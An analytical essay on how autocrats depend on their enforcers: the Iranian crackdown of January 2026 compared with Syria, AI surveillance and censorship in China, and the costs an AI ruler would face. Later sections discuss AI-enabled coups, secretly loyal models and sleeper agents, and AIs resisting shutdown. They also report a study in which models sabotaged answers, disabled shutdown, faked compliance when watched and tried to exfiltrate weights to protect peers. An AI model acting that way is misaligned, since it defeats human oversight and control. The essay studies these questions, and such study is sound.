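In Iran, the security forces stayed loyal to the regime. Shopkeepers in Tehran began protesting on 28 December 2025 after the currency collapsed, and within days people across the country were calling for the end of the regime. On 8 January the government cut off the internet, and that night and the next its forces shot large numbers of protesters. The Revolutionary Guards, their volunteer militia, the Basij, and the police did much of the killing. The Guards are separate from the regular army, and their task is to protect the Islamic system.

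The death toll is disputed. The Iranian government put it at 3,117, including members of the security forces. HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still checking thousands more. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, claimed more than 36,500. HRANA confirms deaths one by one, so it tends to miss people during a blackout, and outsiders could not check the documents behind Iran International's figure. Even the government's figure is about twice the 1,500 deaths that Reuters, citing unnamed Iranian officials, reported for the crackdown of November 2019.

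Nobody outside the regime has its orders or files from those days. The evidence consists of videos, hospital workers' accounts, families' testimony and official statements. It shows that the forces fired and held together, but we can learn little from it about how many men refused or why the others obeyed.

| | Syria, late 2024 | Iran, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Organized rebels with heavy weapons and drones | Crowds, mostly unarmed |
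| Units used | Mainly the regular army, with many conscripts | Mainly the Revolutionary Guards, Basij and police |
| Pay | Very low, with bribes to make up for it | Reduced by inflation, but with access to jobs, contracts and other privileges |
| Ideology | Little beyond family, sect and fear of the rebels | Religious and political vetting, and years of indoctrination |
| Foreign help | Essential, and mostly absent | Not essential, though some reports say that Iraqi militiamen took part |
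| What enforcers could expect if the ruler fell | A promise of safety for soldiers who gave up | Probably trials, revenge or the loss of everything |

The most obvious difference is that Syria's soldiers faced an advancing army, while Iran's Guards faced crowds. Holding a trench against an army is much more dangerous than shooting into a crowd, so the Syrians needed a stronger reason to stay. Assad's forces had fired on unarmed protesters in 2011, and although tens of thousands of soldiers deserted over the following years, the Alawite-led units stayed loyal. If Iran's Guards had faced an army in 2026, some of them might have gone home too.

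Money can't explain the difference by itself. Ordinary members of Iran's forces suffered from inflation as the protesters did, and they still fired. But a Guards officer had more to protect than his salary, because the Guards own companies and control government contracts that a new government would probably take away. Ideology also gave officers a reason to defend the regime, and its effect is hard to separate from that of privilege, because the regime chose and rewarded these men for their beliefs. The regime kept the regular army largely off the streets, so it never found out whether conscripts would have shot their neighbours.

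The rebels in Syria offered soldiers a way out, and after they won they announced an amnesty for conscripts. Iran's protesters had no leadership that could make such an offer, and many were calling for the death of the country's leader. Paine expects an army to stay loyal in this situation because its members would fall with the ruler. Promises of safety were also less believable by 2026. In March 2025, after Assad's supporters attacked the new government's forces, fighters on the government's side killed hundreds of Alawite civilians on the Syrian coast. United Nations investigators estimated that about 1,400 people died in the violence.

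With only two cases and six differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Comparing Syria in 2011 with Syria in 2024 narrows the possible explanations a little. The same family still ruled through many of the same units, but pay had collapsed, the regime's allies had left and the rebels had become a better army. Sect and family ties had changed little, and they were not enough to save the regime in 2024.

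## AI surveillance and censorship in today's autocracies

The Stasi needed a large network of informers to learn what East Germans thought. A ruler might now learn as much with far fewer people by using software that reads messages, recognizes faces and tracks phones.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a well-known version of this argument in The Atlantic in 2018. Twentieth-century dictatorships gathered information in one place but couldn't process it. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, tends to improve with more data. Harari therefore thought that concentrating information, once the main handicap of authoritarian regimes, might become "their decisive advantage in the 21st century". In an article carried by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), Steven Feldstein called AI a game-changer for autocrats. He also thought it would ease their trouble with enforcers, because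 a regime that represses with software needs fewer soldiers and police, who might plot against it.

Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, made a similar point to the political scientist Rory Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* A government that uses machines for surveillance relies less on people with motives of their own. Camera footage can also reach the capital without passing through local officials, who in Putkaradze's model would hide bad news.

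Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) considers what a ruler would do with better information. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 would lead a revolt if they stayed unhappy. A ruler who can't tell which 50 has to keep everybody content, which costs 1,000 if it takes 1 per person. If he knows who they are, and arresting and holding each one costs 5, he pays only 250. Even arresting 199 people, 149 of them harmless, would save him money, as long as the arrests didn't turn others against him.

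Chinese counties adopted digital surveillance at different times, so Xu compared how counties changed after adopting it with how the others changed over the same years. In counties that adopted surveillance, arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, and local governments provided fewer public goods. Hanson and Gallagher argued that some autocrats build schools and clinics because they fear revolt. Xu's results suggest that surveillance weakens that motive.

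### Learning from people who censor themselves

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied to Harari in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. They argued that officials doctor the figures that affect their careers, and that software trained on those figures will repeat the errors. Journalists and courts may expose a biased system in a democracy, but few people dare to in an autocracy, so the system's mistakes can feed back into the data and grow. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, admitted that these claims were only plausible, and thought that a study by Eddie Yang provided the evidence.

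Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* examines automated censorship. A social media company trains a model to distinguish posts that its staff have judged acceptable from those they have judged unacceptable. The model then scores how likely each new post is to be unacceptable, and the company deletes high-scoring posts or sends them to a human reviewer. But the model learns only from what people have written, and people who fear the police rarely write what they most want to say.

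Yang scored ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, with a model that a Chinese social media company had used to detect political sensitivity. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further during political crises, when a ruler most needs fast censorship, as people wrote things they had previously kept to themselves.

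More data of the same kind barely helped. If one post in a million openly calls for a protest, increasing the data from ten million posts to a hundred million raises the number of examples from about ten to about a hundred. But if everyone who wants to protest stays silent or writes in code, even a hundred million posts may contain no open calls.

Yang did get a significant improvement by adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the Chinese government couldn't delete them. Censors in an autocracy can therefore benefit from free speech elsewhere. This only partly solves their problem, because Chinese speakers abroad have different conversations from the ones people in China would have without censorship. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democratic activist and former legislator, adds in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that much of the slang on Weibo doesn't appear on Western platforms.

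Self-censorship on this scale is plausible. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) surveyed 523 Chinese social media users, and 90.4 percent admitted to some self-censorship, for reasons ranging from avoiding deletion to avoiding a police summons. But Yang measured how well a model finds posts that a censor would delete, and a ruler with a poor censorship model could still get good information from other sources, such as the letters of complaint that Dimitrov studied. The damage in a crisis also depends on how long censors take to label the new posts and retrain the model, and they would have little time in a revolt that spreads in days, as Romania's did.

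### Cameras and protests

The strongest evidence that AI helps autocrats concerns facial recognition rather than censorship. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared more than 9,000 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government procurement contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

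Governments that expect unrest buy more cameras, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and fewer cameras would mislead, as simple comparisons do with coup-proofing. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which officials don't control. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that favours protest produced less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also developed more software, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

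An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites the study as evidence that such systems suppress unrest and entrench regimes. The study supports the first claim better than the second, because it measured local protests, not whether a government survived. Although the weather is random, the placement of cameras isn't, so areas with more cameras may also have had more police or stricter officials. The data on unrest came from news reports, so if those areas also suppressed more local news, some protests may have happened but gone unreported.

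Yang's results don't contradict this study, because people can change what they write much more easily than they can change their faces. A company can train software to match faces without knowing what anyone thinks, and that software can identify a protester who has never criticized the government online. Masks can hide faces, and protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras.

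Governments can also identify people after a protest. In 2019, a surveillance system in the Moscow metro identified Nikolay Glukhin after he had demonstrated alone. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, after Russia had left the court's jurisdiction. Someone who knows about such cases has to expect punishment for protesting even if no police officer stops him on the day. In Kuran's model, this raises the number of people who must already be protesting before he will join.

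Surveillance has not ended protest in China. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the China Dissent Monitor, a project whose count of public acts of dissent has continued to rise. But protest could be rising across the country, for instance over unpaid wages, and still be lower where there are more cameras. The count also can't show how many protests there would have been without surveillance.

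### The calibration dilemma

Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, the score at which officials treat somebody as a risk. Lowering the threshold catches more opponents but also more harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that rulers who can't escape it swing between harsh enforcement and sudden loosening, which they call threshold whiplash.

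Their main example is China's Health Code. During the pandemic, the authorities gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones, which could decide whether they could travel, enter a public building or leave home. Some people received red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. One reported cause was errors in phone location data. In 2022, depositors who had lost access to their money in a banking scandal in Henan province tried to travel there to protest, and officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them. The city of Zhengzhou later punished five officials.

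In October 2022 a protester hung banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge that attacked the Covid lockdowns and called Xi Jinping a dictator. The next month, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper in what became known as the White Paper protests. The sheets contained no forbidden words for a keyword filter to detect. On 7 December the government announced its broadest loosening of the Covid rules so far, and the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters.

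These events show that a digital system can make people angry, but they are weak evidence for the calibration dilemma because the Health Code didn't try to predict disloyalty. In Henan, officials deliberately misused the software, as Farrell and his co-authors would have expected, and it made no prediction error. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist who works with Roberts, gave Truex the simpler explanation that the White Paper protests happened because lockdowns had disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. By contrast, few people would notice a system that mistakenly punished one person in a thousand.

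The government could still punish individuals after it dropped the lockdowns. In late 2022, surveillance was worse at warning of protests than at finding the protesters afterwards, which helps a ruler only if he is still in power.

### How accurate would the software have to be?

Anastasopoulos and Lian think the dilemma will last mainly because active opponents are rare. Suppose a population of one million includes 100 of them. A test that is 99 percent accurate for both opponents and everyone else would flag 99 of the 100 opponents. It would also flag 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or about 10,000. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be opponents.

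The arithmetic is correct, but Anastasopoulos and Lian also claim that no amount of processing power can change it, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". Although processing power can't change the base rate, better software and data can change the 99 percent figure.

For half the people on the list to be opponents, the test has to flag opponents at about 10,000 times the rate it flags everyone else. The 99 percent test flags them at only 99 times the rate (99 percent against 1 percent). A test that flagged half the opponents and one harmless person in 20,000 would be accurate enough, putting 50 opponents and 50 others on the list. That standard is demanding but not impossible. A full DNA match is far stronger evidence, although it is evidence of identity, not opinion.

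The ruler can also shorten the list by raising the threshold. The table compares two tests on the same million people, on the assumption that opponents' scores and everybody else's follow bell curves of the same width. When the threshold is set so that both kinds of error are equally likely, the cruder test is 90 percent accurate and the better one 99 percent.

| Harmless people flagged | Opponents found by the cruder test | Opponents found by the better test |
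|---|---|---|
| 99,990 | 90 | Almost all 100 |
| 9,999 | 59 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 94 |
| 100 | 12 | 82 |

The ruler faces the dilemma with either test, because each step down the table spares more harmless people but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI would shift this trade-off without removing it, but the shift here is large. If the ruler will accept only 100 mistakes, he finds 12 of the 100 opponents with the cruder test and 82 with the better one.

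Real scores wouldn't follow bell curves so neatly. Human rights lawyers, foreign correspondents, relatives of dissidents and police informers all resemble opponents in their messages and movements, so many of them would get very high scores. Experienced opponents would learn to avoid telltale signals, for example by leaving their phones at home. Combining kinds of evidence helps only if they go wrong for different people. Two independent 99 percent tests would leave about 98 opponents and 100 other people on the list. If the second test repeated a fifth of the first test's mistakes, the list would include about 2,000 other people.

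The harder limit is that software can't pick out Kuran's would-be protesters from data on their behavior, because they act like other citizens until someone else protests first. AI can therefore improve a ruler's chances of finding people who already organize, write or meet, but it can't find the people a sudden revolt depends on, who haven't yet done anything unusual.

Measuring the public mood is a different task because discontent may be common. List experiments that Carter and colleagues ran in China suggest that at least 30 percent of respondents didn't support Xi. If 300,000 people in a million were discontented, a test of private opinion that was 99 percent accurate would flag 297,000 of them and only 7,000 others. But to build such a test or check its accuracy, the ruler would need a large group of people whose private views he already knew.

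### What a ruler does with a poor list

A list can be useful even if 99 in 100 people on it are harmless, because it narrows the search from a million people to about 10,000. The police can then look through those people's records without their knowing. Human checks still create a bottleneck, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, but checking 10,000 people is much less work than checking a million. Backlash comes mainly when the police arrest or restrict everybody on the list.

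Some rulers arrest everyone on a list that is mostly harmless people. If a ruler thinks that leaving an opponent free is 1,000 times as bad for him as arresting a harmless person, it makes sense to him to do this even when only 1 percent of the list are opponents. Pan argues that Chinese officials have incentives like these and accept many false positives, including mass internment, to avoid any false negatives.

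In Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines personal data from many sources and flags people as suspicious. According to a government bulletin leaked in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention. The risk of flagging innocent people didn't restrain officials, since those harmed belonged to a minority with little power to retaliate.

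Contrary to Anastasopoulos and Lian's hopes, Roberts concluded that more accurate surveillance may anger fewer people, which would strengthen it. Many people in China also support facial recognition because they think it reduces crime. A system that rarely troubled the majority could therefore be popular, and the ruler would face backlash mostly from people he already regarded as enemies.

### Language models and censorship

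Chinese platforms at first relied on human reviewers to censor posts, then added AI as the number of posts grew. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. According to Law, a user of the messaging service WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message stayed visible on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

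Human censors still make the final judgment in doubtful cases. Law cites leaked documents, analysed by the research group InterSecLab, on surveillance systems that China exports. Software in these systems flags suspicious users or traffic, and human analysts review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity. Law says it isn't clear whether AI has made China's internal security cheaper. He cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on internal security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. The internal security figure includes ordinary policing, so it doesn't measure the cost of censorship.

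Large language models may weaken Yang's result. A model trained on text from around the world was trained on a good deal of dissident writing, so its makers have in effect applied Yang's remedy before any censor uses it. Because it can work with meaning as well as keywords, it should also handle paraphrase better than a list of banned words does. It would still have trouble with a joke or symbol that people had just invented.

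China's rules push its own models the other way. Pan told Truex that the models stopped answering questions on forbidden subjects after the government required those for the domestic market to censor their output. She was once using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to plan relatives' visit to the Great Wall when the conversation touched on Mao Zedong and the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket information. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and found that the reasoning sometimes contained information the answers left out. Since the model had this information, a government could presumably use a version that didn't suppress it.

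Other gaps come from a model's training text, so an official can't fix them by switching off a filter. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese-language encyclopedia, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The software learned very different associations from each for words such as democracy, freedom and collective action. Yang (2024) noted in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that Baidu Baike had more than 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia 1.3 million, so training a model on both exposes it to far more of the official version.

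A ruler whose officials rely on such models could end up reading his own propaganda. Roberts found that DeepSeek sometimes refused to analyse Chinese legal documents or got them wrong. She thinks a government that uses its own models for political work may be hampered by how poorly those models handle politics.

Chatbots might also give a ruler a new source of information, because people ask them things they would never post in public. Roberts points out that most people in China will use a few domestic models, which makes the models easier for the state to control. The questions would be revealing only as long as people thought nobody was reading them. If the police began arresting people for their questions, users would start to censor themselves with chatbots too.

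### From an alert to an arrest

Someone still has to act on what the software finds. Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026) argues that autocrats still depend on people to do the coercing, and that these people can shirk, disobey or defect. Anastasopoulos and Lian had already pointed to Iran, where cameras that detected unveiled women didn't prevent the protests of January 2026, and the regime survived because its forces shot people.

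AI surveillance gives the ruler new people to worry about. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Journal of Democracy, July 2026) describes how the Chinese Communist Party hires companies to watch public opinion for signs of trouble. A company that sells surveillance has reason to exaggerate its accuracy, and the official who bought it has reason to agree. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) studied six AI systems in countries from the United States to China, including Xinjiang's platform, and found that operators enabled abuse in part by failing to follow procedures meant to keep a human in control.

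Carrozza and colleagues think that AI may help aspiring autocrats more than established ones. China built its surveillance over decades on top of a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations. A government without such a network can now buy much of the equipment ready-made, but it may lack the people to act on the alerts, and it comes to depend on foreign models. Pan observed that governments would lose the models they relied on for surveillance if China decided to keep its models for domestic use or an American company cut off access.

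## Which costs would fall on an AI that rules by force

AI changes which people a human ruler depends on, but he still depends on people. An AI ruler would also depend on its enforcers, and human soldiers would impose very different costs on it than machines would. Claims about an AI ruler are inferred from models and findings about human dictators, so they hold only as far as the assumptions behind that work do.

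### Human rulers with machine enforcers

The closest case that researchers have analysed in detail is a human ruler whose soldiers are machines. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is a report on this subject from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. It points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people if they surpassed top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. A coup leader who began with human supporters could later replace them too, including his closest allies.

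Such a ruler would no longer have Hiero's problem of guards who could earn more by killing him than by protecting him. But he would have to find out whom the machines really obeyed. Forethought warns that the head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to himself, and that those systems could pass this loyalty on to later systems they help design. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Machines that only pretended to share the ruler's goals might carry out his coup and then take power from him.

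Most rulers could not check any of this themselves. They would have to ask engineers, who would know more about the machines than the rulers did, much as generals know more about the enemy. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, that gap in knowledge makes coups possible.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent projects and divide command over it, so that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. This applies counterbalancing to machines, but it guards against the leader as well as his forces. A dictator could also buy from several suppliers to protect himself from a disloyal one. He would then have several machine armies whose makers had different interests, and rival forces can go to war with each other, as Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces have.

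### Cheap force and hidden opinions

People under an AI ruler would have the same reason to hide their views as people under Ceauşescu, because they would fear punishment no matter who ordered it. Better software would only partly help, since it would still learn from what frightened people dare to write.

An AI that had taken power by force might have less to find out, though, because it could assume that most people didn't want it to rule. Faked applause would then hardly mislead it. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the public accepts it, and that the public would always cheer if it did and would cheer half the time if it didn't. After hearing cheers, the AI should raise its estimate only to 9.5 percent.

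Ignorance is dangerous to a human dictator mainly because it leads him to gamble. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, he gambles to save the expense of mobilizing his forces. Machine enforcers could reduce that expense even if people hid just as much.

The table uses the numbers from the earlier example, with the public cheering an unpopular ruler half the time.

| What the ruler does after hearing cheers | Value if mobilizing leaves him 0.5 | Value if mobilizing leaves him 0.99 |
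|---|---|---|
| Gambles that the cheers are sincere | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Holds a managed election | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| Mobilizes his forces | 0.5 | 0.99 |

When forces are this easy to mobilize, the ruler mobilizes them whether he hears cheers or jeers. He never risks going without them, so nobody can surprise him. He also loses almost all reason to hold elections, even rigged ones. Under the paper's formulas, he would prefer an election to mobilizing only if the public cheered an unpopular ruler between 28.6 and 29.5 percent of the time.

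The ruler then no longer faces the dilemma, but his ignorance still harms his subjects. The model counts the cost of mobilizing to him but leaves out the public, and with it the harm done by curfews, searches and arrests. When force was costly, forty of every hundred rulers were popular and left their forces in the barracks. When force is nearly free, those forty mobilize as well. They lose only a hundredth of the value of holding power, while their subjects live under an unnecessary crackdown. The thirty unpopular rulers who would have left their forces in the barracks and fallen now stay in office.

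This applies to a human with machine enforcers as much as to an AI. It depends on force being reliable as well as cheap, because mobilizing always succeeds in the model. Machines need electricity, spare parts and new chips. If people still supply these things, a strike by power station workers could bring down an AI ruler, as a disobedient army brought down Ceauşescu.

### Paying human soldiers

An AI ruler with human enforcers would have to pay them a premium, just as a human ruler would, because the soldiers could take the ruler's place. In the earlier example, a unit had a 0.3 chance of seizing power worth 100 and would lose 10 if it failed, so the ruler had to pay it 23, although 8 would have been enough to recruit it.

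An AI might be able to change these numbers in its favour. If much of the country's wealth came from the AI's own work, soldiers who overthrew it might get only 40 of the 100. An attempt would then be worth 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10, or 5, and the ordinary wage of 8 would be enough to prevent it. An AI that ran in many places at once would also be harder to overthrow than a human dictator. If the chance of success were 0.1 and the prize were still 100, an attempt would be worth only 1.

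An AI also wouldn't grow old. Mobutu's army lost its reason to defend him once it knew he was dying, and an AI could avoid losing support that way. Its backers might still worry that somebody would switch it off.

Other differences would put an AI at a disadvantage. Hume thought that soldiers obey partly because they believe a ruler has a right to rule, and human soldiers might be slow to believe that of a machine. They could also serve a human government that replaced the AI, since it would need an army. By Paine's reasoning, most of the AI's officers would then have little reason to save it. The exceptions would be those who had killed many people in its service and expected to stand trial, as Iran's Revolutionary Guards might have in January 2026.

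### Soldiers who expect machines to replace them

A ruler who relies on human soldiers while building machines to replace them has trouble making promises the soldiers will believe. He can offer to keep paying them for years, but they know he will have no reason to once the machines work. This is true whether the ruler is an AI or a human.

The simplified example from selectorate theory can show how much this costs. The ruler has a budget of 100 and pays each of his ten backers v a year, and their discount factor is 0.5. Suppose that each year there is also a chance r that he replaces all ten with machines, and that his rival has no machines. The backers stay loyal if

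v / [1 − 0.5(1 − r)] ≥ 10 + 0.1v.

The left side is the value of receiving v every year until the machines arrive, and the right side is the rival's offer.

| Chance each year that machines replace the backers | Pay that keeps each backer loyal | Total bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 52.6 |
| 25% | 6.67 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 8.11 | 81.1 |
| 75% | 9.59 | 95.9 |
| 100% | 11.11 | 111.1 |

If the chance is above about 82 percent, the ruler can't keep his backers loyal even by giving them everything he has. If the rival would also replace the backers immediately, each backer compares only this year's payments, and the ruler still needs the full 100 to match the offer.

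An AI that needs soldiers only until machines can replace them has the same problem as the new democracy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, which cannot credibly promise to keep paying the army it inherits. McMahon and Slantchev reply that the danger of a coup keeps the government paying, but here that danger lasts only until the machines can defeat the soldiers. Soldiers who expect this have reason to seize power or refuse orders while they are still needed.

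A ruler who understood this would have reason to build the machines quickly and secretly. Forethought thinks AI could make a rapid, secret military build-up feasible for the first time, since such a project now takes many people a long time. But soldiers who suspect a secret programme can't tell how much time they have, and some may act against a ruler who has no such plan.

Soldiers with a reason to defect early may still wait, because each is safer if others move first, as in Kuran's model of protest. The ruler can also promise permanent places to a few officers whom the others need, and those officers may believe the promise. The Baath party's military accomplices in Iraq didn't act in time.

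People can't yet examine an AI's workings well enough to tell whether it will keep a promise. If they could, an AI might be better placed than a human to make a believable one. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper on conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability, Goldstein names the difficulty of interpreting AI systems as one cause of misjudgments that could lead to war. The same difficulty would stop a soldier from checking whether an AI that promised to keep him on meant it.

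### Whether machines would share the ruler's goals

An AI that ruled through machines could avoid wages, pensions and resentful officers. It would avoid the danger of a coup only if the machines had no wish to replace it. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general gets b from life under the present regime, on a scale where 1 is being the ruler. If L is his chance of defeating an outside threat, P his chance of overthrowing the ruler and c the cost of trying, he stays loyal when

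bL ≥ PL − c.

If b is 1, meaning the subordinate values the ruler's success as much as its own, the left side is L, and the right side is always smaller because P is at most 1 and the coup costs something. Such a subordinate would never rebel, however strong it was. This is an inference from the formula and not a result in the paper, which assumes that b and c add up to less than 1, so that every general is a would-be ruler. The paper notes that a general who wouldn't attempt a coup even if he were certain to win will always be loyal, whatever his competence and resources.

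For machines, b would measure how far the ruler's success achieves the subordinate's goals. The next table shows how high b has to be if the outside threat and the ruler's own guard each have a strength of 1 and the subordinates are stronger than both.

| Strength of the subordinates | Lowest b that keeps them loyal if a coup costs 0.1 | Lowest b if a coup costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
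| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Subordinates' goals have to be closer to the ruler's when the ruler hands them more force or when they would lose less by revolting. A ruler could tolerate moderate disagreement in a weak force that had much to lose, but it would need near-complete agreement in a force a hundred times as strong as its own guard.

Machines that were not fully loyal would need payment, as soldiers do, though they might prefer computing power to money. If the unit in the earlier example were a machine that lost nothing by failing, perhaps because a copy survived elsewhere, the payment needed to keep it loyal would rise from 23 to 30.

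An AI ruler could try to get around this by using copies of itself as enforcers. Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that we should regard many copies of a system as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. An army of such copies would be close to the case where b is 1. But copies with the same code can have conflicting goals if each aims to keep itself running or to be the one in charge. Copies that did different work and received different training might also develop different goals.

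Copies would also share the same flaws. Forethought makes this point about human governments, warning that a hacker could take over many military systems at once if one AI project had designed them all. An AI ruler would have to choose between enforcers that were all alike, which an outsider might capture together, and enforcers that differed, which might disagree with it. Human dictators face a similar choice between a single army and several rival forces.

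Using machines more capable than itself would be even riskier for the AI. Salib and Goldstein write that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people want, and an AI training its own successors might find this just as hard. They cite Salib's argument that AI systems with goals would have reason not to improve themselves rapidly.

Salib and Goldstein also describe an AI company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals. The company would want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent, so the first system would have reason to resist shutdown or reprogramming. They are describing humans and AI, but the same reasoning applies to any superior that can replace a subordinate with a better match. An AI ruler could also replace its own machines, and the enforcers that shared fewer of its goals would have as much reason to act early as human soldiers who expect to become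 redundant.

### What AI agents have done so far

Nobody has tested whether AI systems would serve another AI as enforcers. The closest evidence comes from tests of whether they follow instructions when other AI systems are involved. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 conference paper, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers told a model about its past interactions with another model, the peer, but did not ask it to protect the peer.

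All eight models nonetheless sometimes acted to save a peer from being shut down, against the user's instructions. They put deliberate errors into their answers, changed system settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected to be monitored, and tried to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server. Models did this even for peers they recognized as uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates as high as 99 percent. They also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when a peer was present.

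This would make purges harder, because a ruler couldn't rely on one machine to switch off another. The deliberate errors would matter too, because a ruler who governs through machines also learns about the country from them. Putkaradze's advisers lied to hide their earlier lies, and these models misreported for a different reason, but the ruler would be equally misinformed. But models that protect a peer might also protect an AI that ruled them. The experiments were only about peers, so they don't show whether models would side with a peer or a ruler if the two were in conflict.

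The reason for the behaviour also matters. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers thought the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models might also have been copying human writing, in which people protect those they care about. A system averse to harm in general might make a poor enforcer, because it could also be reluctant to hurt people. Solidarity among machines would not protect humans, and it could still threaten a machine ruler, as loyalty among Old Bolsheviks worried Stalin in Wintrobe's account.

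Pricing algorithms in simulated markets have also learned to collude without exchanging messages, keeping prices above the competitive level. Setting prices is much simpler than plotting a coup, but a ruler could not be sure that keeping its machine units from communicating would stop them from cooperating against it.

Salib and Goldstein mention an older case of disloyalty involving CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. CICERO persuaded human players to form alliances with it and then broke them. Betrayal is a normal part of Diplomacy, so this shows that an AI can make and break an alliance when that helps it win, but it is weak evidence of what an AI would do elsewhere.

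Developers also want AI to refuse some orders. Anthropic's published guidelines for its Claude models say that Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic itself asks. Forethought recommends such rules because soldiers who refuse illegal orders have been an important check on power throughout history, and automation could remove that check.

A published wish that a model refuse doesn't show that it will refuse under pressure. It is also hard to specify when a model should refuse, as Forethought acknowledges. In a constitutional crisis, several authorities may each claim to be lawful, and a military leader could use AI to prepare a persuasive legal argument for his coup. Commanders may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse their orders. But if the training worked, it would restrain an AI ruler as well as a human one, since enforcers built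 on such a model would refuse both. An AI ruler would have to retrain them or build others, and then work out whether the new enforcers shared its goals.

### A coalition of none

If machines did all the enforcement, an AI ruler might need no human backers. But in the simplified example from selectorate theory, reducing the winning coalition from ten people in a hundred to one cuts the ruler's total bill only from 52.6 to 50.3. The bill falls to zero only when a rival has nobody left worth bribing.

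Such a ruler would have no reason to provide courts, clinics or clean water for its backers' sake. It might still provide them to prevent revolts, as Hanson and Gallagher think some East Asian governments did, but cheap surveillance and cheap force both weaken that motive. Forethought compares the effect with the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue become less accountable because they don't depend on taxpayers. A government that lived on revenue from AI might likewise have less need for its citizens to prosper. The effect would presumably be stronger for an AI ruler that also replaced human workers.

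W, the number of backers a ruler needs, could be above zero even if the coalition included no humans. If an AI ruler depended on ten other AI systems with their own goals, W would be ten, and the ruler would have to share with them. Ordinary people would gain nothing from that unless some of those systems cared about them.

### Would the costs deter an AI from conquest?

Salib and Goldstein think that many AI systems could have good reasons not to attack humans, but that current law gives them the wrong incentives. The law treats an AI as its owner's property, so a system with goals of its own can expect its owner to switch it off or retrain it. It therefore has reason to strike first, and humans who realize this have reason to do the same. Threatening to punish it does little to deter it, because it expects to be switched off or retrained anyway. In Roessler's account of coups, African officers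 who expected to be arrested whatever they did were in a similar position.

One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But small exchanges are enforceable, and each one leaves both sides a little better off. For example, humans might supply computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Over many years these gains could add up to far more than either side could win by fighting.

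War also destroys resources. In one example, a war between humans and AI would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 percent from fighting. Both sides do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent. The range of such divisions is as wide as the share that war would destroy. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would expect 72 percent from war and humans 8 percent, so both would do better with peace if the AI got between 72 and 92 percent.

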